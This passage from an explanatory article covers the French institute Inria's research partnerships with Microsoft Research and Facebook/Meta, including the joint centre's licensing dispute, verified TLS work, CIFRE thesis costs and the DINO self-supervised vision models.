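# Inria's partnerships with US technology companies, including Microsoft Research and Meta

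## Inria and the ways a company can work with it

Inria is France's national public research institute for digital science and technology. Its researchers work on computer science, applied mathematics and artificial intelligence. It has worked with American technology companies for about twenty years. In 2005 it agreed with Microsoft Research to set up a shared laboratory, the Microsoft Research–Inria Joint Centre. After Facebook opened a Paris branch of its AI laboratory, FAIR, in 2015, Inria and FAIR shared doctoral students. Other American firms have worked with Inria through research institutes and software consortia. These arrangements have contributed to a dispute in France over whether publicly funded research and training end up serving American AI companies.

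Much of that dispute depends on who employs a researcher, who chose the subject, and who may use the result. All three differ a good deal between types of agreement.

### The institute

The French state founded the institute in 1967, under the name IRIA, as part of the Plan Calcul, a government programme meant to end France's dependence on American computers. In Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), Sandrine Mazetier, one of its deputy directors general, describes the original purpose as giving the country strategic autonomy in science and technology. The wording has changed since, but the purpose has changed little. The French government states in the research annex to its 2026 budget bill that Inria's main mission is to contribute to the nation's "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to control the technologies, data and skills on which its digital life depends. *La recherche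 et l'innovation pour la souveraineté numérique* (2025), an Inria poster about its work, presents the same mission most prominently. A partnership with Microsoft or Facebook therefore raises questions at Inria that it would not raise at an ordinary university.

Inria is legally a "public scientific and technological establishment", the same status as Inserm, the national medical research institute. It answers to the ministers for research and industry. The state sets its objectives in multi-year performance contracts. The current contract runs from 2024 to 2028, but the previous one, for 2019–2023, matters more to the later dispute. Since January 2024 Inria has also been a "programme agency", coordinating national research programmes in digital technology well beyond its own laboratories. It belongs to INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. In June 2024 it signed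 an agreement with LNE, the national testing laboratory, to prepare INESIA's creation.

Inria's basic unit is the project-team, about 15 to 20 people who work on one research programme for a fixed period, after which evaluators judge it. According to *Institut national de recherche en sciences et technologies du numérique*, on the European Commission's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, Inria has 220 project-teams, most of them shared with universities, and more than 3,800 scientists. Inria's own payroll is smaller, at 3,013 full-time equivalents in 2024 including administrators, because universities and other bodies employ many of the scientists in the shared teams. About two-fifths of the posts on that payroll depended on money Inria had raised itself. For 2026 the government planned 3,418 posts, 107 fewer than in the 2025 budget, with all the cuts falling on posts that depend on money Inria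 raises.

Inria took in €323.2 million in 2024, including a basic state subsidy of €204.7 million. The 2026 budget bill raises that subsidy to €210.8 million. Inria raised the other €118.5 million itself, including €100 million in grants for particular projects and programmes and €11 million from research contracts. The contract figure combines public and private clients, so contracts with companies made up at most 3.4 per cent of receipts. Counting all patent and licence income (€1 million) and earmarked donations (€1.2 million) as company money too would raise that maximum to about 4.1 per cent. Contracts with companies supplied 4.27 per cent of the resources of all the research bodies under the same budget programme in 2024, though the government calculates that share somewhat differently.

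So Inria does not depend on companies, American or otherwise, for its funding. But the figure is a poor measure of how closely it works with them, because a company can pay a doctoral student's salary directly or contribute its own researchers' time, and neither appears in Inria's accounts.

### Forms of cooperation

Inria has repeatedly used six kinds of arrangement with American companies. The table shows the usual pattern for each, but individual contracts can differ.

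| Form | Who employs the researchers | Who pays | Who chooses the subject | Usual owner of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Inria or a partner university | The company | The company, in discussion with the team | The company, or both jointly |
| Joint laboratory | Each side employs its own people | Both sides | A joint committee | As the founding agreement provides |
| CIFRE thesis | The company employs the student, a public body the supervisor | The company, with a state subsidy | Company and laboratory together | As the collaboration agreement provides |
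| Dual appointment | Both, each part-time | Each employer, for its share | Each employer, for its share of the time | The employer for which the researcher did the work |
| Multi-company institute | Mostly the public members | Companies and the state | The institute's governing bodies | Mostly the public members |
| Gift of equipment | Inria or a partner university | The company buys the machines, the laboratory runs them | The laboratory | The laboratory |

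Research contracts tend to stall over who owns the results. *Amplifier la recherche partenariale public-privé* (Caine and Drach-Temam, 2025), a report to the research and industry ministers, found that both companies and laboratories saw the complexity of contracts as the main obstacle to working together. Patrice Caine heads the ANRT, the association that promotes research partnerships in France, and Nathalie Drach-Temam heads an alliance of research universities. They proposed five model contracts. If the laboratory works as a subcontractor, the company owns the results or shares them with the laboratory, depending on the model. If both sides contribute to the research, the company can buy the results or share them. The remaining model covers development and transfer. They wanted to make the models compulsory, but acknowledged that the experts they had consulted did not all agree.

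A company may also have to negotiate with more than one institution over a single team. SIERRA, a machine-learning team in Paris, belongs jointly to Inria, the national research centre CNRS and the École normale supérieure. French law requires institutions that share a laboratory to name one institution that can sign for all of them, but Caine and Drach-Temam observed that many laboratories still had no such signatory. They proposed assigning one by default.

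The same report treats the joint laboratory as the most fully developed kind of public-private partnership. A joint laboratory runs for years with its own research programme, and people from both sides work on the same problems without changing employer. This makes it harder to establish afterwards who contributed what, so the founding agreement has to deal with ownership before there are any results. Caine and Drach-Temam proposed that the state pay the public side one euro for every euro the company commits, while the company could still claim its tax credit. The Joint Centre with Microsoft, which is much older than this proposal, is the main example of a joint laboratory among Inria's American partnerships.

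A researcher with a dual appointment works for both a public institute and a company, and draws a salary from each. The researcher might spend two days a week at the institute and three at the company. An idea that took six months to form is harder to divide between the employers than the researcher's hours, so they need a written rule on ownership and publication. Caine and Drach-Temam suggested a more cautious arrangement, in which a public researcher and a company researcher change places for three to five years, if possible at the same time. They presented it as a way to remove obstacles to mixed careers, so those obstacles evidently still existed in 2025.

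In a multi-company institute, several firms contribute to a common programme and none directs it alone. PRAIRIE, the Paris AI institute that Inria helped to found, works this way. The research chair on markets and learning that Inria's foundation launched in October 2024 is a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Five French companies (Air Liquide, BNP Paribas, EDF, Orange and the railway operator SNCF) fund the chair as patrons, and Michael Jordan, an American emeritus professor at Berkeley, holds it.

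A company that donates equipment normally has no claim on the results. It benefits indirectly, because students and researchers become used to its machines or software, and their published work may be useful to it. The laboratory covers the electricity, maintenance and staff time.

### The CIFRE thesis and what it costs

CIFRE stands for *convention industrielle de formation par la recherche*, an industrial agreement for training through research. The state created the scheme in 1981 and the ANRT administers it. Under the procedure described in Université Paris Nanterre's *Financer sa thèse* (2026), a company and a public laboratory first agree on a subject, which must meet a need of the company and count as scientific research. The candidate must have a master's degree and have worked for the company for no more than nine months. The ANRT then has three months to judge the scientific quality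 of the project, the company's capacity to carry it out and the coherence of the collaboration. It accepted 93 per cent of projects in 2024 and funded 1,750 theses.

The company hires the student full-time, on a three-year or permanent contract, and the student enrols at a doctoral school under an academic supervisor. At Nanterre, students usually spend 70 per cent of their time in the company and 30 per cent in the laboratory, and the ANRT's minimum is 20 per cent. The company and laboratory also sign a collaboration agreement covering supervision, confidentiality, ownership of the results and any payment to the laboratory. They used to have six months after acceptance to sign. A decree of December 2025 requires them to sign before the thesis begins, according to Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026 Décret n° 2025-1398 du 29 décembre 2025*.

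The company must have an establishment in France, but these conditions do not require French owners, so an American group's Paris subsidiary can apply. The scheme brings people as well as knowledge into companies. Nearly one graduate in three stays with the company, and after five years 75 per cent work in the private sector.

The company pays the doctoral student's salary for such a thesis and receives a subsidy of €14,000 a year through the ANRT. The minimum salary in 2026 is €27,600 gross a year, which equals the public minimum of €2,300 a month that the government set for doctoral students in Légifrance's *Arrêté du 26 décembre 2022 modifiant l'arrêté du 29 août 2016* (2022). The company also pays social charges. In its *Couts moyens salariaux*, the agricultural research institute INRAE puts the full cost of a public doctoral contract at €40,848 a year at 2026 rates, and the example below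 uses that figure for a private company.

It can usually claim the research tax credit as well, since the Ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, the research ministry, counts a CIFRE student's work as eligible. A ministerial answer to the deputy Hervé Féron, from the years after a 2008 reform, gives the method: take the student's salary with charges, add a flat percentage for overhead, subtract the subsidy, and multiply by 30 per cent. The overhead allowance was then 75 per cent. It later came down. According to Les-aides.fr's *CIFRE*, a guide to business subsidies, the credit came to at least €10,595 on an older minimum salary of €23,484, which works out exactly if charges are 40 per cent and overhead is 50. The example assumes an overhead rate of 40 per cent:

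0.30 × (€40,848 × 1.40 − €14,000) = €12,956 a year

| Over three years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary and social charges, which the company pays out | €122,544 |
| State subsidy | −€42,000 |
| Research tax credit | −€38,868 |
| Net cost to the company | €41,676 |

On these assumptions, the state covers about two-thirds of the cost of employing the student if the company claims the credit, and about one-third if it does not.

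Supervision is an additional cost with no standard price. For example, Inserm (2026) budgets €60,100 a year for a researcher at the bottom of its scale in its most expensive zone. A tenth of that person's time over three years would cost about €18,000, and most thesis supervisors are more senior. The laboratory pays for supervision unless the collaboration agreement requires the company to contribute. Caine and Drach-Temam proposed a flat fee to save time in negotiations, where some public institutions sometimes struggle to justify the full cost of their research.

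Companies often pay more than the minimum. ANRT's *Les dispositifs CIFRE* (2023) reports an average salary of €31,000, when the minimum was €24,529. The subsidy does not rise with pay, so companies that pay more cover a larger share of the cost. At €50,000 a year, with the same assumptions, the state would cover about 55 per cent.

Whether this is good value for the public depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the state would have funded the same student on an ordinary doctoral contract, it saves about €41,700 but gives up some control over the subject and perhaps over the results. If the company would have hired the student anyway, the state has spent about €81,000 for little benefit. The government relies on studies in which one euro of tax credit led to roughly one more euro of company research, but that is an average over all claimants and may not hold for a particular laboratory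 in Paris.

### Permissive and copyleft licences

With software, who owns the results can matter less than the licence the owner releases them under. Free-software licences let anyone run, study, change and redistribute a program, but on different conditions. A permissive licence requires little beyond credit to the authors, so a company may build the code into a closed product and keep its own changes secret. CeCILL-B, a French licence that Inria helped to write, is permissive. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms, with its source code. A company can still use and even sell copyleft code, but it cannot distribute a closed version. The first public dispute over Inria's work with Microsoft was about this difference.

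## The Microsoft Research–Inria Joint Centre

Inria's Joint Centre with Microsoft Research initially worked mostly on mathematical proof, software security and the handling of scientific data. A dispute over licences began before the centre had an address or a contract.

### From the announcement to the opening

In Prague on 2 February 2005, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, announced the programme behind the centre. According to CORDIS's *Microsoft unveils new European research initiative*, he wanted to speed up European innovation in science and computing and to create a network of elite research centres. Microsoft called the programme EuroScience, a name that an association of European scientists had been using since 1997. The programme offered up to 30 doctoral scholarships a year, according to *Microsoft invests in EuroScience* (2005). A news item about the clash of names, *Bill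 Gates' EuroScience initiative surprised president of EuroScience* (2005), put the budget at $40 million and mentioned "strict licence conditions" on the grants.

On 26 April 2005, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, and his counterpart at Inria, Gilles Kahn, signed a memorandum of understanding. François d'Aubert, the minister for research, announced it with Ballmer beside him. The planned laboratory at Orsay, south of Paris, would have about thirty researchers, RT Flash reported at the time. According to Lacour (2005), in *Microsoft et l'INRIA vont créer un laboratoire commun à Orsay (91)* on the French free-software news site LinuxFr, it would be the second laboratory under Microsoft's European programme and the company's first partnership with a public research body.

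Le Monde expected Inria and Microsoft to sign the contract on 25 October 2005, according to a note attached to *Des licences "Shared Source" de Microsoft* (Blancher, 2005), also on LinuxFr. They inaugurated the laboratory at Orsay on 11 January 2007.

Sources give different starting dates for the centre because they count from different events. Microsoft's web page about it uses 2005, the year of the agreement. When Microsoft announced a later renewal, it said the laboratory opened in 2006 and the inauguration took place in January 2007.

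### The dispute over results

Inria's researchers learned of the plan from the business newspaper Les Échos on 21 April 2005, five days before the signing. The Inria section of SNCS, a researchers' union, wrote an open letter asking management to explain. Management confirmed that talks were under way and promised to give staff the details on 27 April, the day after the public ceremony.

The section set out its case in SNCS's *Microsoft, Inria, attention !* (2005). It believed that a public institute should produce knowledge as a common good, which for Inria meant publications and software, and it doubted that Microsoft would let these be released freely. It did not object to working with industry, and had complained the year before that companies took too little part in research.

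Two things made the doubt reasonable in April 2005. First, Europe was in a political fight over software patents. The European Parliament had voted against them in September 2003, and the Council had reopened the question in May 2004. A patent on a method can stop people using it even when the code is free, so Microsoft's position on patents mattered as much as its position on licences. Second, the union found a standard contract that Microsoft offered European universities for funding doctoral students. Clause 7.2 required the university to ensure that the resulting intellectual property "does not include any Publicly Available Software". The contract was good evidence of what Microsoft asked for when it could set the terms, but nobody had yet written the one with Inria, and a national institute might not accept the same terms.

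The union also compared Microsoft's planned investment, which the press had reported as €10 million, with a possible saving in public spending. In May 2004 Jean-Pierre Raffarin, then prime minister, had suggested that the administration could save €50 million by switching to free office software. A research budget and a possible saving are different kinds of sums, but the union's point was that the state could afford to fund such research itself.

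The first replies did not fit together well. Kahn said that people should not fixate on intellectual property, because the research was fundamental and nobody intended to sell the results. Bernard Ourghanlian, Microsoft France's technical director, said that the company remained "fiercely opposed" to the GPL, and that the centre's work could be commercialised in any way except under that licence. Ruling out a licence in advance made little sense if nobody meant to sell anything, but it made more sense if Microsoft wanted to keep the option of putting the code into its own closed products, which the GPL would have obstructed. By November Kahn was more cautious, and told a staff committee that the projects had no commercial use "in the short term".

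In a press release quoted by Lacour, Inria promised that researchers would publish their results and that the scientific community would get tools and prototypes free of charge. Inria and Microsoft would decide jointly on any commercial use, under French rules. At the signing, they added that they would co-own the results. D'Aubert cited precedents, including Inria's work with Thomson and Philips. These assurances addressed the fear of secrecy, but a tool that scientists may use free of charge is not necessarily free software. A small company, for example, might have no right to use it.

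The October contract went further. According to the terms relayed on Blancher's page, the joint team's software would carry an open-source licence, and the partners would patent only inventions that were neither software nor algorithms. The patent condition addressed the union's worry about software patents, at least for work done inside the centre. *Microsoft se convertit au libre* (dwd, 2005) reports that Le Monde's headline had Microsoft "converting" to free software to work with Inria.

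Jean-Jacques Lévy, the centre's director, was the first to name the licence, at the inauguration. In an interview quoted by nullstring (2007), in *Inauguration du labo commun INRIA-Microsoft*, he said that Kahn had always insisted on a contract limited strictly to fundamental research, with software under a free licence of the CeCILL-B type. This gave the union the free release it wanted and let Microsoft avoid copyleft. Any French start-up could use the centre's code on the same terms as Microsoft.

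The union's other fears were harder to address in a contract. Its Inria section returned to the subject in VRS (2006), the union's magazine, complaining that researchers were under growing pressure to win contracts and exploit their results. Of the 31 indicators that the state used to measure Inria's "scientific breakthroughs", 27 concerned contracts and exploitation. Microsoft, meanwhile, was offering time for long-term work without a product in view. The section asked whether public researchers would now have to beg for money for short-term projects while rich companies took over long-term research.

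This argument is more interesting than the one about licences, but harder to test. It implies that the Microsoft agreement was attractive because it offered what the state had stopped providing. If so, generous terms would make the problem worse by drawing good researchers towards subjects that Microsoft also wanted to study.

The article also cited a warning from Le Monde's journalist Michel Alberganti that Microsoft might use its financial power to draw Inria into a public relations exercise and gain a foothold there. The CeCILL-B licence could not prevent this, because Microsoft would benefit from Inria's name under any licence and would have a say in the choice of projects. According to Microsoft Research's *Inria Joint Center* (2021), a committee of representatives from Inria, Microsoft Research and Microsoft France oversees the centre's projects and looks for new ones. Its listed members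 include Ourghanlian.

### A machine-checked proof in algebra

On 3 May 2005, a week after the memorandum, Inria announced a complete computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The union thought the timing convenient. The proof did come from joint work by Inria and Microsoft Research, which if anything shows that the two could already work together without a centre. It does not count as a result of the centre because it came before the contract and the laboratory.

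The centre's best-known result in mathematics is a proof of the odd order theorem, or Feit–Thompson theorem, which a team led by Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed in September 2012. The theorem is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the five rotations that leave a regular pentagon looking the same. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", meaning that one can take it apart, layer by layer, into pieces in which the order of the operations makes no difference. Their proof, which filled about 250 pages, became a foundation for the classification of all the finite "simple" groups, the basic pieces that make up other finite groups.

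Gonthier's team wanted to find out whether a computer could check a proof of that length, though few mathematicians doubted the theorem itself. They used Coq, a proof assistant that originated at Inria and is now called Rocq. The user writes definitions, statements and proof steps in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A reader who trusts the core and agrees with the definitions does not have to trust the people who wrote the proof.

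Printed proofs omit routine steps, use notation that only a trained reader can interpret, and cite results from other books. Coq accepts none of this, so the team had to formalise large parts of ordinary algebra, including linear algebra and the theory of finite groups, before it could reach the theorem itself. Microsoft Research reported that at an event in May 2014 Gonthier described how they had borrowed methods from software engineering to package this mathematics into components that others could reuse. The work took about six years and came to roughly 150,000 lines.

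The library, Mathematical Components, has probably been more useful than the theorem. Its developers released it under CeCILL-B, so the licence Lévy had named in 2007 did apply to the centre's most prominent piece of mathematics. It is hard to argue that Microsoft captured this result, but a software company was never likely to want to keep a proof about finite groups secret. The union had said in 2006 that the appealing subjects of the first projects should not distract people from the risk of appropriation.

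### Secure connections on the web

The work on internet security was closer to Microsoft's business. Browsers protect a connection to a bank or a shop with HTTPS, which relies on the TLS protocol. The browser and the server begin with a "handshake", in which they agree on encryption methods, the server proves its identity, and the two establish a secret key. Much can go wrong because TLS has many versions and options, and an attacker may be able to alter messages in transit.

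Cédric Fournet of Microsoft Research and Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Inria led a team that wrote miTLS, a version of TLS with a mathematical proof of its security. The programmer states the properties that each part of the code must have, such as that no one without the key can learn the message, and another program verifies that the code has them. The guarantee depends on assumptions, such as the strength of the underlying encryption, but if they hold, it covers every possible run of the program, whereas ordinary testing covers only the runs that somebody tried.

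Writing the proof also obliged the team to work out exactly what the protocol permitted, and this helped them to find flaws in other people's software and in TLS itself. Microsoft Research lists three attacks that came out of the research:

- **3SHAKE**, the triple handshake attack, affected users who identified themselves with a digital certificate. A malicious server that such a user had logged in to could pose as the user at a different server.
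- **FREAK** exploited weak keys that American export rules had imposed in the 1990s and that many servers still supported. An attacker could get the server to send one, and some browsers accepted it although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read the traffic.
- **Logjam** achieved something similar against another way of agreeing on a key. In this case the weakness lay in the protocol, so even a browser that followed the rules could be vulnerable.

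Everest, the project that followed, aimed to replace the vulnerable components. Its members built verified cryptographic code fast enough for ordinary use, which developers could substitute for existing libraries. Mozilla began using code from HACL*, one of Everest's libraries, in the Firefox browser in 2017.

Laurent Massoulié, who succeeded Lévy as director, said that the researchers had not anticipated this line of work when they began with formal methods. That supports Kahn's case for fundamental research. It also shows why his assurance about commercial use could only be provisional, because secure connections are valuable to a company that sells a browser and cloud services. The work also benefited Mozilla, which competes with Microsoft in browsers, and anyone who used the web, once browser makers and server operators repaired the flaws.

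### Renewals and the shift to AI

In 2014 Microsoft announced that the partners had renewed their agreement until 2017. The centre had started with two fields, formal methods and the analysis of large scientific datasets, and now had four: formal methods, machine learning on very large datasets, image analysis (including medical scans), and privacy and recommendation on social networks. By then its researchers had produced over 500 publications and 12 public software releases, and 23 doctoral students had defended their theses since 2007. Jean Ponce of Inria and the École normale supérieure had led a project on building three-dimensional models from photographs, which contributed to Iconem, a French start-up that records threatened archaeological sites.

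The next renewal came in 2018. Microsoft called it the fourth phase and gave its main goal as speeding up the adoption of AI in France. It named five research projects:

- Everest
- machine-learning algorithms for the cloud
- cryptography and the basic mechanisms of blockchains
- computer vision for mixed reality, in which a headset adds images to the wearer's view
- TLA+, a language for describing systems of many cooperating computers so that engineers can find design errors before they write the code

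More than 60 per cent of the centre's research effort now went into AI-related subjects. The partners also promised to advise start-ups in AI Factory, a programme at the Paris start-up campus Station F.

| | 2007 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | About 30 | 70 (40 from Inria, 30 from Microsoft) | Over 50 |
| Students, postdocs and other temporary staff | Not given separately | 30 | 25 |
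| Announced research | Two fields | 11 projects | 5 projects |

The figures overstate the centre's size as a laboratory because they count people who contributed to its projects, many of whom had other work. They do suggest that the centre was smaller in 2018 than in 2014.

The change of subjects is relevant to the union's fear about influence. In 2018 Microsoft said that its cloud service, Azure, would greatly simplify the work on distributed algorithms, and researchers on a vision project were developing tools for HoloLens, the company's headset. Inria alone might well have chosen other applications. But an earlier project, A-Brain, which ended in 2013, had already used Azure to look for relationships between genes and brain images and to test Inria's own data-storage software. In the same period, another team was building an online encyclopedia of mathematical functions, which had no obvious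 connection to a product.

Inria's interim head, François Sillion, also welcomed the new focus on AI, and the French government had made AI a national ambition. The evidence is equally consistent with Microsoft steering Inria and with both organisations following the same trend. Telling these apart would require knowing which projects the management committee turned down.

### Whether the centre is still active

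The centre was active in May 2021, when it launched two projects on quantum computing, one on correcting errors in quantum hardware and the other on algorithms. Both appear in Microsoft's list of eleven current projects, along with work on curiosity-driven machine learning and a study of Software Heritage, a very large archive of source code.

Later records of the centre are sparse. The latest event Microsoft lists is a workshop for doctoral students and postdocs in Lausanne in March 2022. In September 2026 Microsoft Research's page about the centre still advertised "eleven active projects", but Microsoft had not changed the page since March 2024, so it is poor evidence that all eleven were still running.

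It is also unclear whether Massoulié still directs the Joint Centre. In September 2026, his homepage listed his Inria team, his chair at PRAIRIE and his post as scientific director of Inria's Paris centre, but did not mention Microsoft. An undated biography from the Prairie Institute still lists him as the Joint Centre's director.

Some of the work has certainly continued. *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2025), from LORIA, a computer-science laboratory in Nancy, records a year of improvements to the TLA+ proof system by a team that includes Inria researchers. The team lists Microsoft as a partner and still uses the Joint Centre's web address for the software. But some of its support for TLA+ work now comes from elsewhere. The TLA+ Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has taken over the language, and its founding members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to Microsoft's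 *TLA+ Foundation aims to bring math-based software modeling to the mainstream*.

The available sources do not establish whether the Joint Centre still operates as a laboratory. Most likely, it has wound down without a public announcement, while some of its researchers and software projects have continued under other arrangements.

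## Facebook AI Research and the doctoral students it shared with Inria

Unlike Microsoft, Facebook opened its own laboratory in Paris and shared doctoral students with Inria's teams, so the cooperation depended more on individual theses and supervisors than on a common programme.

### The Paris laboratory and the gift of servers

On 2 June 2015, Facebook announced FAIR Paris, its third AI laboratory, after those in California and New York. Research Professional News (2015) reported that it would have room for six researchers. Facebook (2015) said it had chosen Paris because France had some of the world's best researchers, and that it hoped their work would help improve News Feed, photos and search. It already had a "collaborative agreement" with Inria, and this agreement would create openings for joint work by researchers, doctoral students and postdocs. Facebook did not give the terms, whereas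 Microsoft and Inria had named a software licence by the time their laboratory opened.

Inria staff also began moving to FAIR. Matthijs Douze, a permanent research engineer at Inria in Grenoble, went there on leave in November 2015, according to his Inria page.

In February 2016, Facebook launched a programme to give 25 servers to European research institutions (Facebook, 2016). The servers contained GPUs, graphics chips well suited to training neural networks. Institutions had to apply, describing their research and how many people would use the machines. Later that year, VentureBeat reported that 22 servers were going to university departments in nine countries, including France. One recipient was Thoth, an Inria computer-vision team in Grenoble. The team's activity report records a gift of two servers "with 8 GPUs" (Inria, 2019), which probably means eight each, the most the design could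 hold.

Yann LeCun, who then led FAIR, explained the conditions in an interview published in RUSSOFT's *Russian university joins Facebook's artificial intelligence project* (2016). Recipients had to publish their results and algorithms openly, and Facebook would not ask for exclusive rights, so both the company and its competitors could use the results. Facebook also got to know the laboratories, because FAIR planned to work with them on their research and offer internships to their students.

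### The 2018 expansion

Facebook announced a much larger commitment on 22 January 2018, the day President Macron received the heads of 140 international companies at Versailles. *Training 1 Million People and Small Businesses in Europe by 2020* (Quilty, 2018) describes a €10 million investment in AI in France. The money would raise the number of doctoral students at FAIR Paris from 10 to 40, and pay for scholarships, ten servers and open datasets for French public institutions. Separately, Facebook would double its team of researchers and engineers from 30 to 60.

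Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive*, reported that Facebook would spread the €10 million over five years. Campus France's *Choose France* put the sum at three times the laboratory's existing budget. On the 2026 figures used earlier for a CIFRE thesis, 30 extra students would cost about €6.1 million over five years, or about €2.1 million after the state subsidy and the research tax credit. Facebook may well have paid its students more than the minimum, and it did not specify whether the €10 million was its spending before or after public support.

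There is no public record of a separate agreement with Inria in 2018. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that Facebook would in time strengthen its existing partnership with the institute, but Quilty's announcement refers only to "French public institutions". So does Facebook's July update (2018), which gives the starting number of doctoral students as 15 instead of 10. A later recruitment page, Meta's *FAIR Paris*, names the research ministry and the ANRT as partners and invites students to work with "a public research lab". The evidence shows only that Facebook launched a general programme in 2018 in which Inria and other institutions could take part.

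### How a shared thesis worked

Inria's report on Thoth shows how the arrangement looked from inside one team. Between 2016 and 2019 four students began theses there with Facebook:

| Student | Start | Supervisor at Inria | Supervisors at FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauline Luc | 2016 | Jakob Verbeek | Camille Couprie |
| Alexandre Sablayrolles | 2017 | Cordelia Schmid | Hervé Jégou, Matthijs Douze |
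| Mathilde Caron | 2018 | Julien Mairal | Armand Joulin, Piotr Bojanowski |
| Lina Mezghani | 2019 | Not given | Not given |

The report identifies the first three as CIFRE students, so Facebook employed them while Inria supplied an academic supervisor.

Besides the salary, the main attraction for doctoral students was probably access to computing power. In its July 2018 announcement, Facebook offered students linked to FAIR "the computational resources to pursue large-scale learning research". Few public teams could let a doctoral student use dozens of GPUs for weeks.

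Some of the students' supervisors moved from Inria to FAIR. Douze, one of Sablayrolles's supervisors at FAIR, had come from Inria two years earlier. Verbeek, who supervised Luc for Inria, became a research scientist at FAIR Paris in January 2020, according to his homepage, *Jakob Verbeek*. Facebook described dual appointments as common at FAIR and gave examples from New York University, McGill and several other universities, but none from Inria. A shared post would at least have let Inria keep part of Verbeek's time.

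Students and their supervisors could and did publish their work. In a recruitment notice, *AI Research Assistant (PhD)*, Meta says it expects thesis work by both the company and its academic partner to be "open science and open source". This expectation is not a contractual right. The collaboration agreements that settle ownership are not public, but the licences on the finished code and models are, including those for work that followed from Caron's thesis.

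### The DINO models

DINO is a method for training a computer to recognise what is in an image without telling it what any image contains. Before DINO, researchers usually trained such systems on photographs that people had labelled "dog" or "bicycle". Labels are expensive, and a single word leaves out most of what is in a picture.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, used two copies of the same neural network, a "student" and a "teacher". The program cuts several pieces out of a photograph: by default two large ones and eight small ones, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the procedure. The teacher receives only the large pieces, and the student receives all of them. Each network turns a piece into a list of probabilities over a set of categories that have no meaning at the start. The training then adjusts the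 student so that its list for one piece comes closer to the teacher's list for another piece of the same photograph. The quantity it reduces is

−Σ P<sub>teacher</sub> log P<sub>student</sub>

added up over the categories and over the pairs of pieces. Suppose that the student receives only a dog's ear and the teacher most of the dog. The student can match the teacher reliably only if it has picked up that such ears go with such animals.

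The teacher is not trained directly but is a slowly changing average of past versions of the student. After each training step, its parameters become a weighted average of their previous values, which count for at least 99.6 per cent, and the student's. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher performed better than the student throughout training, so the student had a better model to imitate.

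The method would fail if both networks produced the same output for every image, because they would then agree perfectly without having learned anything. Two corrections were together enough to prevent this. The first subtracts a running average from the teacher's output so that no one category can dominate. On its own, this would push the output towards equal probabilities for every category, so the second correction sharpens the teacher's probabilities to favour a few categories.

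The first DINO models learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the labels removed. The researchers then used the labels to test what the networks had learned. With a simple classifier added on top, the best model identified 80.1 per cent of the test images correctly. A smaller model reached 77.0 per cent, against 79.8 per cent for a network of the same design trained with labels. More surprisingly, the network's attention maps traced the outlines of objects, although the training data did not mark them.

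Of the seven authors, only Caron and Mairal listed Inria as an affiliation, and Caron also listed Facebook. Joulin and Bojanowski were also authors, so Caron wrote the paper with all three of her supervisors.

The second version mainly increased the scale of training. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with 1.2 billion images from the web and selected 142 million that resembled images in existing curated collections. They also added a second task, in which some patches of an image are hidden from the student and it learns to match the teacher's output for them. This improves how the network represents small areas, which matters for tasks such as measuring depth or outlining a tumour. The largest model had 1.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the team used it to train smaller models. On most tests, these smaller models beat OpenCLIP, the best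 openly available alternative, which had been trained on images with captions.

DINOv2 had 26 authors. Mairal was the only one who worked for Inria but not for Meta, as Facebook was by then called. Timothée Darcet, Pierre Fernandez and Alaaeldin El-Nouby were affiliated with both.

When larger networks were trained for a long time, their descriptions of whole images kept improving while their descriptions of the parts got worse. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a technique called Gram anchoring. A Gram matrix records how similar each patch of an image is to every other patch. Training pulls the student's matrix towards that of an earlier teacher, from before the decline (*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"*, 2025). The descriptions of patches can still change, but patches that were similar stay similar. The largest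 model had 6.7 billion parameters. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), it learned from 1.689 billion images taken from public posts on Instagram, which Meta owns. Inria is again listed as an affiliation on *DINOv3*, with Meta and WRI, an environmental research institute, and Mairal is again an author.

| | DINO (2021) | DINOv2 (2023) | DINOv3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, about 1.3 million | 142 million | 1.689 billion |
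| Parameters, largest model | 85 million | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own DINOv3 licence |

The first two versions of DINO are under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets any company build them into a closed product. Meta's licence for DINOv3 also allows commercial use, but under conditions set by the company. People outside the partnership have benefited from the models. *UltraBench 2* tests DINOv3 on ultrasound images, and the polyp study uses DINO models to find growths in the bowel.

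As the models grew, Inria's researchers still contributed ideas and got credit for them, but they could do less of this work without Meta. Caron and colleagues reported that a reduced version of DINO reached 76.1 per cent accuracy after three days on only two servers with eight GPUs each. Facebook had probably given Thoth the same number of GPUs in 2016, though the older chips were slower. A public team could therefore hope to repeat the work and build on it. For DINOv2, preparing the images alone took 160 GPUs almost two days. Oquab and colleagues released the models and the code for training on "any data", which is useful to a laboratory that has its own images and enough computers. By 2025 the images came from Meta's own social network.

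### Where the students went

The fullest account of careers after FAIR Paris is *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a Meta-funded study by the economics consultancy Asterès. Asterès used LinkedIn to trace 123 people who had worked at the laboratory since 2015, including 64 doctoral students. By April 2025, 42 of the students had finished; 16 of them were still at Meta and 26 had left.

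Asterès also found that 50 of the 59 researchers and engineers had stayed with the company, an unusually high proportion for this field over ten years. It checked its list with current FAIR staff, who may have forgotten some people who left early, so I would put more weight on the student figures.

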